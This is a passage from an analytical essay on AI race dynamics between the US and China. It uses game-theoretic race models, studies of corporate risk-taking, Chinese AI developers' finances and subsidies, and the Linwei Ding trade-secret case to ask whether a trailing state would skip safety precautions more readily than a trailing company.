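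Shih's account therefore supports both positions. The Party's fear for its power makes it want restraints on AI, but also makes it reject good advice. In Shih's view, Party leaders will accept a worse policy to avoid any loss of power, even when their survival isn't at stake. They count scientists becoming more independent as such a loss, though those scientists would be the people most likely to find out that an AI system was unsafe.

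### Four differences, each with two readings

Both positions rely on the same features of states. The table shows how each feature could make a trailing state more or less risky than a trailing company.

| How a state differs | Why this could lower risk | Why this could raise risk |
|---|---|---|
| It does not go bankrupt | Losing one round is survivable, so it need not bet everything on the next | It can keep funding a dangerous project after private investors would have given up |
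| It has security bureaucracies | Officials already look for AI they can't control and can shut it down | They look mainly for political threats and may conceal accidents |
| It can steal and subsidize | It can catch up by copying and spending instead of skipping tests | It can acquire abilities it doesn't know how to make safe |
| It regulates its own laboratories | It can make all of them follow the same precautions | It can waive the precautions when it is in a hurry |

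The risk of bankruptcy does not always distinguish companies from states. Shih says Chinese state banks will lend to a company in a strategic sector even if it never makes a profit, which would protect some AI developers from that risk. But DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Shih believes private investors provided most of its money. Some Chinese developers may therefore fear failure as much as American ones do, while their government does not.

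Security officials could also urge caution and help China catch up at the same time. Chen's ministry handles both foreign espionage and political security at home, so it could warn the leadership about an uncontrollable Chinese system while stealing an American one.

A trailing state that can steal a model is probably less tempted to skip tests, at least at first, because copying a working system is a surer way to catch up. Alexander's version of fast following relies on such copying. But a state that steals a model's parameters may not get the monitoring tools or the staff who know where the model fails, in which case it would be taking a different risk, perhaps without realizing it.

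A government's clearest advantage over a company is its power to regulate. In the race model of Han and colleagues, competition can lead developers to skip precautions that would benefit them all. A government can solve this problem among its own laboratories by requiring them all to take these precautions, which no single company can do. It can't bind laboratories abroad, so a leadership worried mainly about the US would still feel pressure to skip precautions.

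### What divides the two positions

Fast following works when the follower can stay close enough to copy the leader and expects to be able to live with the leader's success. A state that fell too far behind to copy, or that expected the leader to use AI against it, might no longer be willing to wait. The fast-following argument could therefore be right about China today but wrong if tighter controls pushed China back several years.

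Whether states differ also depends on why trailing companies cut corners. If managers do it because they fear running out of money, a state that can't run out has much less reason to copy them. If they do it because they are ambitious or think the technology is harmless, a state's leaders could easily do the same.

A trailing state that can rent chips, distill American models and steal techniques has little need to take safety risks to catch up. Successful export controls would block some of these options. China could then have no better choice than to wait, as supporters of controls hope, or it could find the riskier options more attractive.

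How much risk a trailing company or state accepts could depend on who makes the decision, even if everything else were the same. Company founders who want AGI, security officials who fear unrest and industrial planners with adoption targets would probably choose different levels. Shih's account of Chinese politics suggests that Xi could make the decision alone, but only if the relevant information reached him. It might not, because people who report bad news in China have sometimes suffered for it.

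The record of earlier technology races could settle some of this question, but single accidents won't settle it. Chernobyl shows how badly a secretive state can handle an accident, but it doesn't show whether the same state would have been more careful if it had been ahead.

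## How distance and hostility change the decision to cut corners

In several race models, a trailing state's choice to wait or gamble depends mainly on how far behind it is and how hostile it is to the leader. The models' builders assume that each side weighs its odds and picks the better option, so the models are not evidence about how governments behave. But they help show when a gamble would make sense, and so what someone who predicts that China will act recklessly has to believe about its position.

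### A race in which states can wait

In Han and colleagues' model, every racer keeps moving and chooses only whether to take precautions. Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe modeled a race between states in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, published in 2022 by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group. A state in their model can also wait until it understands the technology better.

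Two states are racing to be the first to use a new technology successfully, which would give the winner a military or political advantage. Each round has the same steps.

1. Each state sees how much it and its rival know about the technology.
2. Each decides whether to deploy the technology now or wait.
3. A state that deploys also chooses how powerful a version to use. A more powerful version is more likely to win the race, but the state understands it less well, so it is also more likely to cause a disaster.
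4. A victory or a disaster ends the race. Otherwise each state has some chance of learning more before the next round.

A disaster hurts both states, and both would rather lose the race than suffer one. How much each state minds losing depends on enmity, meaning how bad it thinks the other's victory would be. Britain would presumably not take great risks to beat the US to a new weapon, but Russia might.

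Because knowledge grows by chance, a trailing state that waits may still catch up with its rival or even overtake it. Knowledge also makes any given version safer, so a patient state may later get the same power at less risk. But the rival might win in the meantime.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that a trailing state waits if it is only moderately hostile to the leader or not very capable. For a moderately hostile state, losing isn't bad enough to justify risking a disaster. A state with little capability would probably fail even if it deployed the best version it had, so it would risk a disaster for little chance of winning. But a state that is both very hostile and close to the leader's level takes the risk, because its technology might already be good enough to win and it finds losing to the leader unacceptable.

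Whether a narrower gap between two states is safer depends on how hostile they are to each other. When hostility is high, the shared risk falls if the trailing state catches up, because it no longer has to rely on technology it barely understands. When hostility is low, a wide gap is safer because the trailing state stays out of the contest.

A further result is that safety research can lose some or all of its benefit when both states are holding back from the riskiest technologies, because making those technologies somewhat safer can tempt the states to use them. This could matter for Chinese developers who expect to rely on American safety work. A method that halved the danger of a system might persuade a cautious follower to deploy it.

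### A worked example

The numbers below are an illustration. Nobody has measured them for China or any other state.

Suppose that losing the race is worth 0 to the trailing state, winning is worth *W*, and a disaster costs *D* = 1. Cutting corners brings a disaster with probability *d* = 0.1, while playing safe brings none. The state does better by gambling if

(1 − *d*) × *p*(risky) × *W* − *d* × *D* > *p*(safe) × *W*

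where *p*(risky) and *p*(safe) are its chances of winning with and without cutting corners. (The 10% of cases that end in disaster bring no victory, which is why the left side begins with 1 − *d*.) Putting in the values for *d* and *D* and solving for *W* shows how much winning has to be worth before the gamble pays.

| Position | Chance of winning if safe | Chance of winning if risky | Gambles if *W* is above |
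|---|---|---|---|
| Far behind | 2% | 5% | 4 |
| Close behind | 20% | 40% | 0.625 |
| Level | 50% | 62% | about 1.7 |

If *W* is 1, meaning that winning is as good as a disaster is bad, only the close follower cuts corners. It expects 0.26 from cutting corners and 0.20 from playing safe. The state that is far behind would expect to lose 0.055 by cutting corners, and the level state would expect 0.458 instead of 0.50.

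*W* represents hostility here because it measures how much better winning is than losing. When *W* is 0.5, no state gambles. At 2, the level state gambles along with the close follower. At 5, all three states gamble, so distance no longer affects the decision once hostility is high enough.

The level state's caution depends heavily on the assumption that cutting corners would raise its chance of winning only to 62%. If that figure were 70%, it would cut corners whenever *W* was above about 0.77. The gain should be smaller for a level state because it already has a good chance of winning without the risk, but how much smaller is a guess.

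The caution of the state far behind also depends on assuming that cutting corners is equally dangerous whether or not that state wins. Suppose instead that only the winner can cause a disaster. The state far behind would then gamble whenever *W* was above 0.2, the close follower above 0.25 and the level state above about 1.07. The state far behind would be the most willing to gamble because cutting corners would be dangerous only if it won, which is unlikely.

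*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each decide whether to pause work on superintelligence or race toward it. In the model, a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. Near parity, both states are strongly tempted to race. When the gap is wider, one possible outcome is "Subversion", in which the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the trailing state races because it sees a chance to overtake a rival that has slowed down.

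When the winner gets everything and luck plays a small part, their formula predicts that a state level with its rival will join a pause if it thinks losing control of AI would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. For a trailing state, that threshold keeps rising toward 4.2 as the gap widens, so in this model a state that falls far behind becomes more tempted to cut corners instead of giving up.

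The assumption that a losing side can cause a disaster seems more realistic for AI, because a system does not have to be the best in the world to help someone make a pathogen or to escape its developer's control. But the trailing state's decision depends on what its leaders believe. If they believed that only superintelligence was dangerous, and that they were unlikely to build it first, they would see little to fear in trying.

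### When a small lead is enough to win

A state gains more by cutting corners if a small advantage reliably turns into victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, call this property decisiveness and write it as *m*. Each state in their model has a research capability *x* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its performance is *k* = *x* − *s*, so every unit of safety costs a unit of performance. State 1 beats state 2 with probability

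*e*^(*m* × *k*₁) / (*e*^(*m* × *k*₁) + *e*^(*m* × *k*₂))

The winner then uses the technology and avoids a disaster with probability *s*. Each state values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 minus the level of enmity. At the maximum enmity of 1, a state considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

To see the effect of decisiveness, suppose a state lowers its safety by 0.2 and its rival doesn't respond. The formula gives these changes in the state's chance of winning.

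| Decisiveness (*m*) | Level in performance | 0.2 behind | 0.6 behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% to 55% | 45% to 50% | 35% to 40% |
| 5 | 50% to 73% | 27% to 50% | 5% to 12% |
| 20 | 50% to 98% | 2% to 50% | below 0.1% either way |

When luck largely decides the race, cutting corners gains a state about five percentage points at any of these distances. In a highly decisive race, it gains nearly 50 points for a state at or near the front and almost nothing for one well behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. They suggest that races become more decisive over time, because researchers learn what the technology requires and how quickly more effort will produce it.

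The most extreme case is a race in which the better performer always wins and both sides know the size of the capability gap. The leader's best level of safety is then the gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9 and a gap of 0.45, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the trailing state chooses 0.05. The trailing state is far more reckless, but the leader has given up just enough safety to win, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If the gap were 0.9 or more, the leader could win with full safety. With no gap, neither side would take any precautions.

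In this case, a wide gap is always safer, and the danger comes from a leader with a close rival. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe reach a different result, partly because states in their model can wait and learn, and because a trailing state can cause a disaster by deploying too early. In the basic version of the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a state that loses does no damage, however careless it was.

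Without that assumption, the loser's safety matters too, and the overall risk is higher. Each state bears a smaller share of the consequences of its own choices, so it has less reason to be careful, and the loser is usually the weaker and less careful side. AI probably resembles this version more closely, because developers that fall behind keep releasing models, and if the weights are open, other people go on using them.

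The risk also depends on what each side knows about capabilities. If capabilities are public, states have less reason to cut corners when they see they are far apart, and more reason when they see they are close. If each side knows only its own capability, weak states cut the most corners because they suspect they are behind. In a simulation with high enmity, public knowledge was safer than private knowledge when decisiveness was below about 6, and more dangerous above that.

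AI companies can see only part of their rivals' progress. Anyone can test a released model, but companies keep their newest systems to themselves. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models competition between AI firms, assumes that rivals see a firm's internal capabilities only after a delay. Chinese leaders can therefore tell roughly how far their own companies trail released American models, but they have to guess how far they trail the unreleased ones. If they overestimated the gap, they might become more desperate than the real gap would justify, or they might give up.

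Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider what happens if autocracies mind disasters less than democracies do. Autocracies then take more risks, and democracies racing against them lower their own safety in response. They base this assumption on research finding that democracies take more care to avoid casualties in war. That research is weak evidence about AI accidents, and a Party that fears losing political control might mind some AI disasters more than an elected government would.

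### Anthropic's case for a long lead

Anthropic makes the best-known argument that a close race is worse than a wide gap, because a close race discourages both companies and governments from taking precautions. If American models led by 12 to 24 months, China would have to wait until 2029 or 2030 for abilities those models gained in 2028. Anthropic thinks this lead would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules, and would improve the prospects for safety talks with China.

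The theory offers Anthropic some support. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when a race is decisive and both sides can see the gap, a leader gives up safety because its rival is close. It is harder to say how the trailing side would respond to a long American lead, and the disagreement about that depends on a few assumptions.

Anthropic treats closeness as the source of pressure on both sides, so both should relax as the gap widens. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a very hostile trailing state can become more cautious by catching up. The dangerous move in the worked example is from level to close behind, but China is already behind, so tighter controls would push it from its present position toward far behind. The example's threshold for gambling rises from 0.625 to 4 between those two positions. The danger of a close and hostile follower is therefore not enough to show that controls will make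 China reckless. Someone making that case also has to argue that the controls would leave China in the middle of the range, or that something else would change as well.

Hostility is the factor most likely to change. In Anthropic's good scenario for 2028, Chinese AI companies sell to few customers outside a narrow group of autocracies, and the US uses its lead to influence Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. To Beijing, that scenario shows how bad losing would be. In the worked example, a state pushed far behind still gambles if *W* rises above 4. The models hold hostility fixed, so they can't show how much a campaign to hold a rival back would increase it. But Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more enmity never makes states choose more safety, and Roussel and colleagues find that a pause is harder to sustain when winning matters more.

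In all three models of races between states, the race ends when somebody wins. Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and describes a continuing contest for advantage instead. If that is right, the trailing side always has another chance, and has less reason to gamble than the models imply. But Anthropic also expects an advantage in compute to grow into a durable lead in AI. The trailing side may see little difference between facing a lead that keeps growing and losing the race outright.

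Finally, a lead over China would not end the competition among American companies. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing for a commercial prize, with no foreign rival. In the model, the companies take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They would take 69 months under a common rule that set the pace in their joint interest. If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and risk falls much less than under the common rule.

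Gan took the 18 months and several other inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the figures describe that scenario rather than a forecast. But the general point doesn't depend on the exact figures, since a 24-month lead over DeepSeek does little for a company whose closest competitor is a few weeks behind it in California. The extra time would make American AI safer only if the government required every company to use it for safety, or if the companies agreed to do so themselves.

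### What the models leave out

Each state in these models is a single actor with one set of preferences. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that real policy results from political contests within each country, citing American parties that have to win an election every four years.

Companies can also act without any decision by the state, and a Chinese developer might be desperate while the leadership is patient. The developer has less to lose from a disaster, because limited liability caps its owners' losses and most of the harm would fall on other people. If a company counted only a tenth of the damage, all the thresholds in the worked example would fall by a factor of ten. At *W* = 1, the company would gamble from any of the three positions. A state that bears more of the damage would want to stop the company, but it would first have to find out what the company was doing.

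Both papers also omit theft. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave spying for future research, and *Safety Not Guaranteed* treats knowledge as arriving by luck. Theft would give a trailing state an alternative to cutting corners, but it would also make it easier to become a close follower, which is the position in which a hostile state cuts corners.

None of the three models includes the possibility that the trailing state foresees the leader pushing it further behind and acts first. That omission matters for export controls, which governments announce in advance and tighten over several years. A state that expected to fall from close behind to far behind would have a reason to risk cutting corners while it could still catch up.

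### Whether China is close behind or far behind

Most current estimates put China's capability lag at three to nine months. In the models, a state counts as close if cutting corners would give it a much better chance of winning, so a six-month lag could be either near or far. It would be small if the contest lasted another 20 years and very large if the leader were three months from winning.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) suggests that a follower can have a short lag and still be far from winning. In its model, a trailing state advances through its own research, which adds a certain amount each month, and by copying the leader, which closes a fixed share of the remaining gap. As the gap shrinks, there is less left to copy, so copying can bring the follower close to the leader but not past it.

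Suppose the follower is six months behind and the leader suddenly stops. If the follower worked at the leader's pace, it would catch up in six months. Gan instead uses the AI Futures Project's judgment that it would need about 12 months. For the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time to both be right, copying has to account for about 81% of the follower's progress at the start. The follower's own research would run at only 13% of the pace the leader would manage at full speed with equally capable models. With as much compute as the leader, the follower would catch up in 4.4 months.

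The 81% follows from the lag and catch-up time that Gan chose, and nobody has measured it. In a simpler version of the calculation with the same 12-month catch-up time, copying accounts for 94% of the follower's progress at a four-month lag and 58% at an eight-month lag. Gan also assumes that the follower develops AI at full speed unless it joins an agreement to pause, so the model can't show whether falling behind makes the follower less careful.

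Still, the picture fits what is known about China. Its companies have far less compute than American ones and rely partly on distillation to keep up. If most of their progress comes from copying, skipping safety tests would speed up their releases but do little to put them in the lead. China at the end of 2026 is probably closer to the state that is far behind than to the close follower on the measure that matters in the theoretical models, even though its AI models are only months behind.

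That judgment is most likely to be wrong if AI systems begin to do most of the research on their successors, because a lead of a few months could then decide the outcome. It could also be wrong if Chinese leaders see their odds differently. In the worked example, with *W* at 1, a state whose true chance of winning by cutting corners was 5% would still cut them if its leaders believed the chance was 40%.

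## Bankruptcy, subsidy and the fear of failure

The worked example assumes that whoever decides to cut corners bears all the losses from a disaster, but a company's owners bear only some of them. Trailing companies may also cut corners because they fear bankruptcy, which a trailing state has no reason to fear.

Fear of bankruptcy doesn't explain two of the usual examples of haste. Google made about $60 billion in profit in 2022, a few months before it launched Bard, and Meta made about $62 billion in 2024, a few months before it released Llama 4. xAI, which was losing money when it released Grok 4, fits better. The fear may still matter for some companies, but it can't be the only thing that makes them hurry.

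### How limited liability changes the example

Limited liability is the rule that a company's owners can lose no more than they invested, however much harm the company does. Suppose an AI disaster does $250 billion of damage and the developer is worth $50 billion. Even if a court took everything the company had, its owners' loss would be only a fifth of the damage. In the worked example, where a disaster counts as a loss of 1, they lose 0.2. The table shows how much winning has to be worth (*W*) before cutting corners is the better choice, with the same 10% chance of disaster and the same chances of winning as before.

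| Position | Bears the full loss | Loss capped at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Far behind | 4 | 0.8 |
| Close behind | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| Level | about 1.7 | about 0.34 |

When *W* is 1, the company gambles even when it is far behind, whereas a state in the same position that bore the full loss would play safe. But the company also gambles when it is level with its rival. Limited liability therefore gives every company a reason to take more risk, and does not by itself explain why trailing companies would take more risk than leaders.

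It could explain that if trailing companies are worth less, because their owners would then have less to lose. For a developer worth $5 billion, the cap would be 0.02 and the threshold when far behind would fall to 0.08. A developer worth $250 billion would bear all the damage, so its threshold would return to 4. The extreme case is a company that will fold unless it wins. Its owners lose their money whether it causes a disaster or comes second, so a disaster costs them nothing extra. They would cut corners for any prize in all three positions in the table.

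The comparison also assumes that the state counts all the harm from an AI disaster. Much of that harm could fall on other countries, and leaders who face no elections might not count all the harm at home. A leadership that counted only a fifth of the harm would have the same thresholds as the company.

### What companies in trouble do

Owners may gain from a gamble, but managers usually decide whether to take it, and researchers disagree about what managers do when a company is doing badly. In an influential model that James March and Zur Shapira proposed in 1987 and 1992, managers focus on either the performance they think the company ought to reach (the aspiration level) or the point at which it fails (the survival point). Managers focused on the aspiration level see a bad year as a gap to close and take more risk as the gap grows, while those focused on survival take less risk as failure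 gets closer.

If that is right, the companies closest to bankruptcy should be cautious. Miller and Chen (2004) ran the first tests of the model on data about organizations in *Variable organizational risk preferences*. Falling results went with more risk-taking among low, medium and high performers, though the size of the effect differed between the groups. This contradicts the model's prediction that the lowest performers would be cautious.

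Wiseman and Bromiley (1996), in *Toward a Model of Risk in Declining Organizations*, found the reverse in a sample of declining companies, where worse results led to less risk-taking. Audia and Greve (2006), in *Less Likely to Fail*, searched for studies showing that performance below the aspiration level changed how much risk companies took, and found only six. Four showed an increase in risk-taking and two showed a decrease.

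Audia and Greve suspected that size explained the conflict, because a large company can survive many bad years and a small one can't. They followed 11 Japanese shipbuilders from 1974 to 1995, the smallest with 538 employees and the largest, Mitsubishi, with 78,104. The risky decision they studied was whether to expand a factory, which is hard to undo if orders fall. When returns fell below the company's own recent level, small shipbuilders expanded less, while large ones expanded more on some measures and showed no clear change on others. The difference remained after Audia and Greve controlled for cash flow, so running out of money probably wasn't the only reason small companies expanded less.

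Audia and Greve also found that trailing other shipbuilders in the same year had no significant effect on a company's expansion, while doing worse than its own past did. They think the managers saw their companies as too different from one another to compare. An earlier study by Greve found that comparisons with rivals mattered a great deal in radio broadcasting, where stations are more alike. AI developers probably resemble radio stations in this respect, since they are all ranked on the same public benchmarks.

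A different theory, threat rigidity, predicts that threatened organizations stick to what they know. It rests on *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (Staw, Sandelands and Dutton, 1981), which reviewed earlier studies of individuals, groups and organizations under threat but collected no new data. The paper argued that all three take in less information and concentrate control in fewer hands, which pushes them toward their most practiced response. *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) still listed as open problems which threats cause rigidity and under what conditions.

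An organization can become more rigid without becoming more careful. An AI company's most practiced response may be to release the next model on schedule. When control moves to a few people at the top, a safety researcher also has a harder time reaching them with bad news. The same could happen in a ministry.

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) measured safety, which none of these studies did, using data on 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Rose compared each airline's accident rate with its operating margin in the previous year, so the cost of those accidents could not have reduced the profits. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with about 7% fewer accidents (3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42), though that estimate is only marginally significant. The effect was larger and more precisely estimated when Rose compared each airline with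 itself in better and worse years, which makes it unlikely that bad managers were simply causing both losses and accidents.

The effect came mostly from smaller airlines. Rose's comparison of each airline with itself over time implies that the same rise in margin would cut their accidents by about a fifth. The largest airlines showed no clear effect. Accidents are so rare that the accident data alone could not rule out an equal response from airlines of every size, but data on less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986 did. Rose named three possible explanations (a shortage of money for safety, limited liability and weaker incentives to protect a reputation) but could not tell them apart.

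A subsidy would make airlines safer if they skipped maintenance because they couldn't afford it, but it might not help if their owners were gambling with other people's lives because they had little left to lose.

A later study by Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University, covering 133 US airlines and 915 accidents between 1990 and 2007, conflicts with Rose's. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines’ profitability and their accident rates*, accident risk was highest when an airline was very close to its profit target, and fell by about 7% for every 10% that results deviated from the target in either direction. Airlines doing much worse than in their recent past were among the safest. Madsen attributes this to people unknowingly taking risks to reach a goal that is just within reach. The weightlifters similarly gambled most when they were just behind the leaders.

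The shipbuilders and Rose's airlines are easier to reconcile. Factories and maintenance both cost money, so a small company in trouble might well cut back on both. For an AI developer, cutting corners mostly resembles skipping maintenance, because it saves time and staff. A much larger training run, or a plan to hand research over to AI systems, is closer to building a new factory. Nobody has tested this explanation on AI developers, but if it holds for them, a trailing developer short of money would skimp on testing, while one with a rich backer would have less need to skimp but might gamble on one of those larger projects.

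### What a state has in place of bankruptcy

A state can fund a losing project for decades. In the 1970s, the Hungarian economist János Kornai studied how such support affects the organizations that receive it. State enterprises in socialist Hungary rarely closed when they lost money, because the government covered their losses with grants, tax breaks or loans it did not expect them to repay. Kornai called the expectation of a state rescue a soft budget constraint.

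Long before any rescue, managers who expect one have little reason to watch their costs, and they start projects that a cautious bank would refuse to fund. Governments find it hard to stop the rescues. Once a ministry has paid for half a factory, finishing it can look cheaper than writing it off and laying off the workers.

Whether a soft budget constraint makes an AI developer more careless depends on what the rescue covers. Take the company that is far behind, with *W* at 1 and its loss from disaster capped at 0.2, and suppose the state promises it support worth 0.5 if it loses the race.

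| What the state promises | Expected value if safe | Expected value if it cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.020 | 0.025 |
| Support after a commercial failure, but not after a disaster | 0.510 | 0.453 |
| Support after either | 0.510 | 0.523 |

If the state promises no support, the company cuts corners. If the state promises support only for commercial failure, the company plays safe, because it would lose that support after a disaster. If the promise covers disasters too, the company cuts corners again. A close follower cuts corners in all three cases, but it gains only 0.01 by doing so when support covers only commercial failure, compared with 0.14 when the state promises nothing. Governments may find it hard to keep support that limited. After an accident, a government would find it difficult to abandon a developer that the army and the banks depend on, and the developer's managers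 would know that.

The leaders of a state can also lose their jobs, which is much like losing a company. In 1994 the political scientists George Downs and David Rocke used the term "gambling for resurrection" for what a leader may do in a war that is going badly. Citizens can't easily judge whether a war was a good idea, so they judge by results and remove leaders who lose. A leader who expects removal has a reason to keep fighting or to escalate, because further losses fall mostly on soldiers and taxpayers, while a lucky turn could save the leader's position. Removal caps what the leader can lose, much as limited liability does for a company's owners.

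Gambling for resurrection means taking a long shot because one expects to lose everything otherwise. Some American savings banks did this in the 1980s. They were insolvent but could still attract federally insured deposits, which they put into speculative property loans.

China's leaders would gamble this way over AI only if being behind threatened their hold on power, and there is little sign that it does. A lag of a few months is hard for the public to see, and China has trailed in advanced chips and jet engines for decades without a leader losing power over it. Xi Jinping removed the presidency's term limits in 2018, and nobody has openly challenged him since. China has also blocked imports of Nvidia chips, which leaders who feared for their jobs would be unlikely to do.

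An AI disaster at home might well threaten the leadership more than being in second place does. Victor Shih's account of the Party's fears supports this view.

Chinese leaders would be closer to the position that Downs and Rocke describe if they believed that American AI was about to make their nuclear weapons useless, or if they were already losing a war. An autocrat who loses power may also lose his freedom or his life, so the motive to gamble would be strong if it ever arose. It is more likely to arise among lower officials who have promised results on AI and expect to lose their posts if they fail.

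### Chinese developers and their investors

Most of China's frontier AI developers are companies with investors, losses and rivals. Two of them, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and MiniMax, trade on the Hong Kong stock exchange and publish accounts. The figures below come from Yicai Global's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss* (2026) and *MiniMax’s Shares Rise After Chinese AI Firm Narrows Loss* (2026), and from Bu's *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%* (2026). A dollar was worth about 6.8 yuan.

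| | Z.ai | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, all of 2025 | 724 million yuan | $79 million |
| Revenue, first half of 2026 | 954 million yuan | $117 million |
| Research and development, first half of 2026 | 2.1 billion yuan | $297 million |
| Net loss, first half of 2026 | 2.1 billion yuan | $358 million |

Z.ai lost a little over two yuan for every yuan of revenue, and MiniMax lost about three dollars for every dollar. Both net losses were slightly smaller than a year earlier, but the adjusted losses reported in Caijing's *透视大模型双雄中报* (2026) grew by 12% at Z.ai and 111% at MiniMax. MiniMax's adjusted figure excludes share awards, listing costs and changes in the paper value of some liabilities, so it better reflects what the business itself loses.

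On their revenue alone, both companies would fail within months. They survive because investors are eager to pay for growth. Z.ai sold its shares at 116.20 Hong Kong dollars in January 2026, and they stood at 1,230 on September 1.

Moonshot and DeepSeek are private and don't publish their losses, but they have had no trouble raising money. Moonshot raised more than $2 billion in May 2026. After releasing Kimi K3 in July, it raised another $3.5 billion, more than the $1 billion to $2 billion it had sought, at a valuation of $35 billion, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose headline gives the valuation in Singapore dollars. By September it had filed to list in Hong Kong. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) put its value in a further round at $50 billion,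 compared with $66 billion for Z.ai and about $74 billion for DeepSeek.

At those valuations, the owners of all three have a lot to lose from a disaster that ruined the company, unlike the owners of an airline that cuts maintenance to get through the winter. Still, funding tends to depend on how well a company's models perform. Moonshot raised more than it asked for because K3 came close to the American frontier, and a disappointing successor could make the next round much harder. Z.ai's chairman, Liu Debing, has said that a lead on any single leaderboard is likely to disappear quickly. Such a developer fears a late or mediocre release more than this year's loss, so it has a reason to shorten testing even when it has plenty of cash.

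### How much the state shields them

One way the Chinese state supports these companies is by buying shares. China Mobile, a state-owned phone company, invested in Moonshot's May funding round. Some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions invested in DeepSeek's round of nearly $16 billion, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. Shih's description of DeepSeek as mostly privately funded may therefore be out of date. Z.ai raised 1.8 billion yuan in March 2025 in rounds that involved investment arms of local governments in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. That amount would cover about five months of its losses at the early 2026 rate.

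In January 2025 the government also set up a national fund for AI investments with 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion). That was half of what DeepSeek alone later raised, and the fund has to spread it across a whole industry.

Other support makes computing cheaper. Several cities give AI companies vouchers that pay part of the cost of renting computing power. In July 2025 Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of vouchers for many companies to share, less than a third of what Z.ai alone spent on research in six months. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that local governments in provinces with many data centers, such as Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, were offering to cut large data centers' power bills by up to half if they used Chinese chips. Chinese chips need more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work, so part of that subsidy only offsets a cost that the government's own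 chip policy creates.

These sums help the companies but fall far short of guaranteeing their survival. A state fund that buys shares loses its money along with the other shareholders if the company fails. China also has enough AI developers that Beijing could let one fail without abandoning the industry, so the sector probably has a softer budget constraint than any company in it.

The case of Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-linked chip company, suggests how a rescue might go. It defaulted on its bonds in 2020. In a court-supervised restructuring, a group that included state-backed investors took it over and kept it running. The former chairman, Zhao Weiguo, lost control of the company and in 2025 received a suspended death sentence for corruption. The company survived, but the case gave observers no reason to think that the state protects the people in charge.

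Chinese developers also depend on customers whom Beijing can't replace. MiniMax earned 61% of its revenue outside mainland China in the first half of 2026, and Moonshot was in talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about hosting its models. Either company could lose that business after a serious accident, whatever support it had at home. Moonshot also needs regulators' approval for its stock market listing, and has already had to move its legal home from offshore to China in order to list. A model that embarrassed the government could put that approval at risk.

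At the end of 2026, subsidy probably protects these companies only a little from commercial failure, and private money protects them much more. For now, they have much the same reasons to hurry as American startups. Tighter export controls could change that. If the lag grew and private investors lost interest, the state might become the main source of money for the developers it chose to support. Those developers would then worry less about bankruptcy and more about disappointing the government.

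## Theft, copying and sabotage as ways to catch up

Investors and subsidies can keep a Chinese developer in business, but they can't get it the chips that American law keeps out of China or the methods that American companies keep secret. Chinese developers have gotten some of both by other means. If those means work better than skipping tests, a trailing state may have less need to cut corners than a trailing company does. A state can also sabotage the leader's projects, which no company could hope to get away with.

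American companies have taken each other's secrets too. In 2020 Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who went from Google's self-driving car project to Uber, pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret from Google, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison. Uber had already settled a related lawsuit by giving up shares worth about $245 million. A Chinese developer that copies an American rival runs much less risk of prosecution or a lawsuit at home, provided its own government doesn't mind.

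### The case of Linwei Ding

The clearest court record of AI secrets taken for use in China is the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires that the thief meant to benefit a foreign government or knew the theft would. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding took more than two thousand pages about Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. The jury's findings did not include the theft of any model's weights.

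Prosecutors said Ding had acted on behalf of China's government. While still at Google, he was founding an AI company in China, and he later applied to a Shanghai government program that recruits technical talent. But in August the judge threw out all seven espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in the ruling, Law360 reported in *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

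The trade secret convictions stood. Miller (2026) reported a sentence of one day less than a year, well short of Levandowski's. Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*), and in October the US sanctioned five Chinese entities connected to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

Ding behaved much like Levandowski, another ambitious engineer trying to build a company. As far as the trial evidence showed, the Chinese state's role was to offer rewards that made such a company attractive. The case is weak evidence about what Chinese intelligence services do, because a competent service would be harder to catch than Ding was. Daniel Kokotajlo has said that American companies assume China has already penetrated them, which may be right but has not been established.

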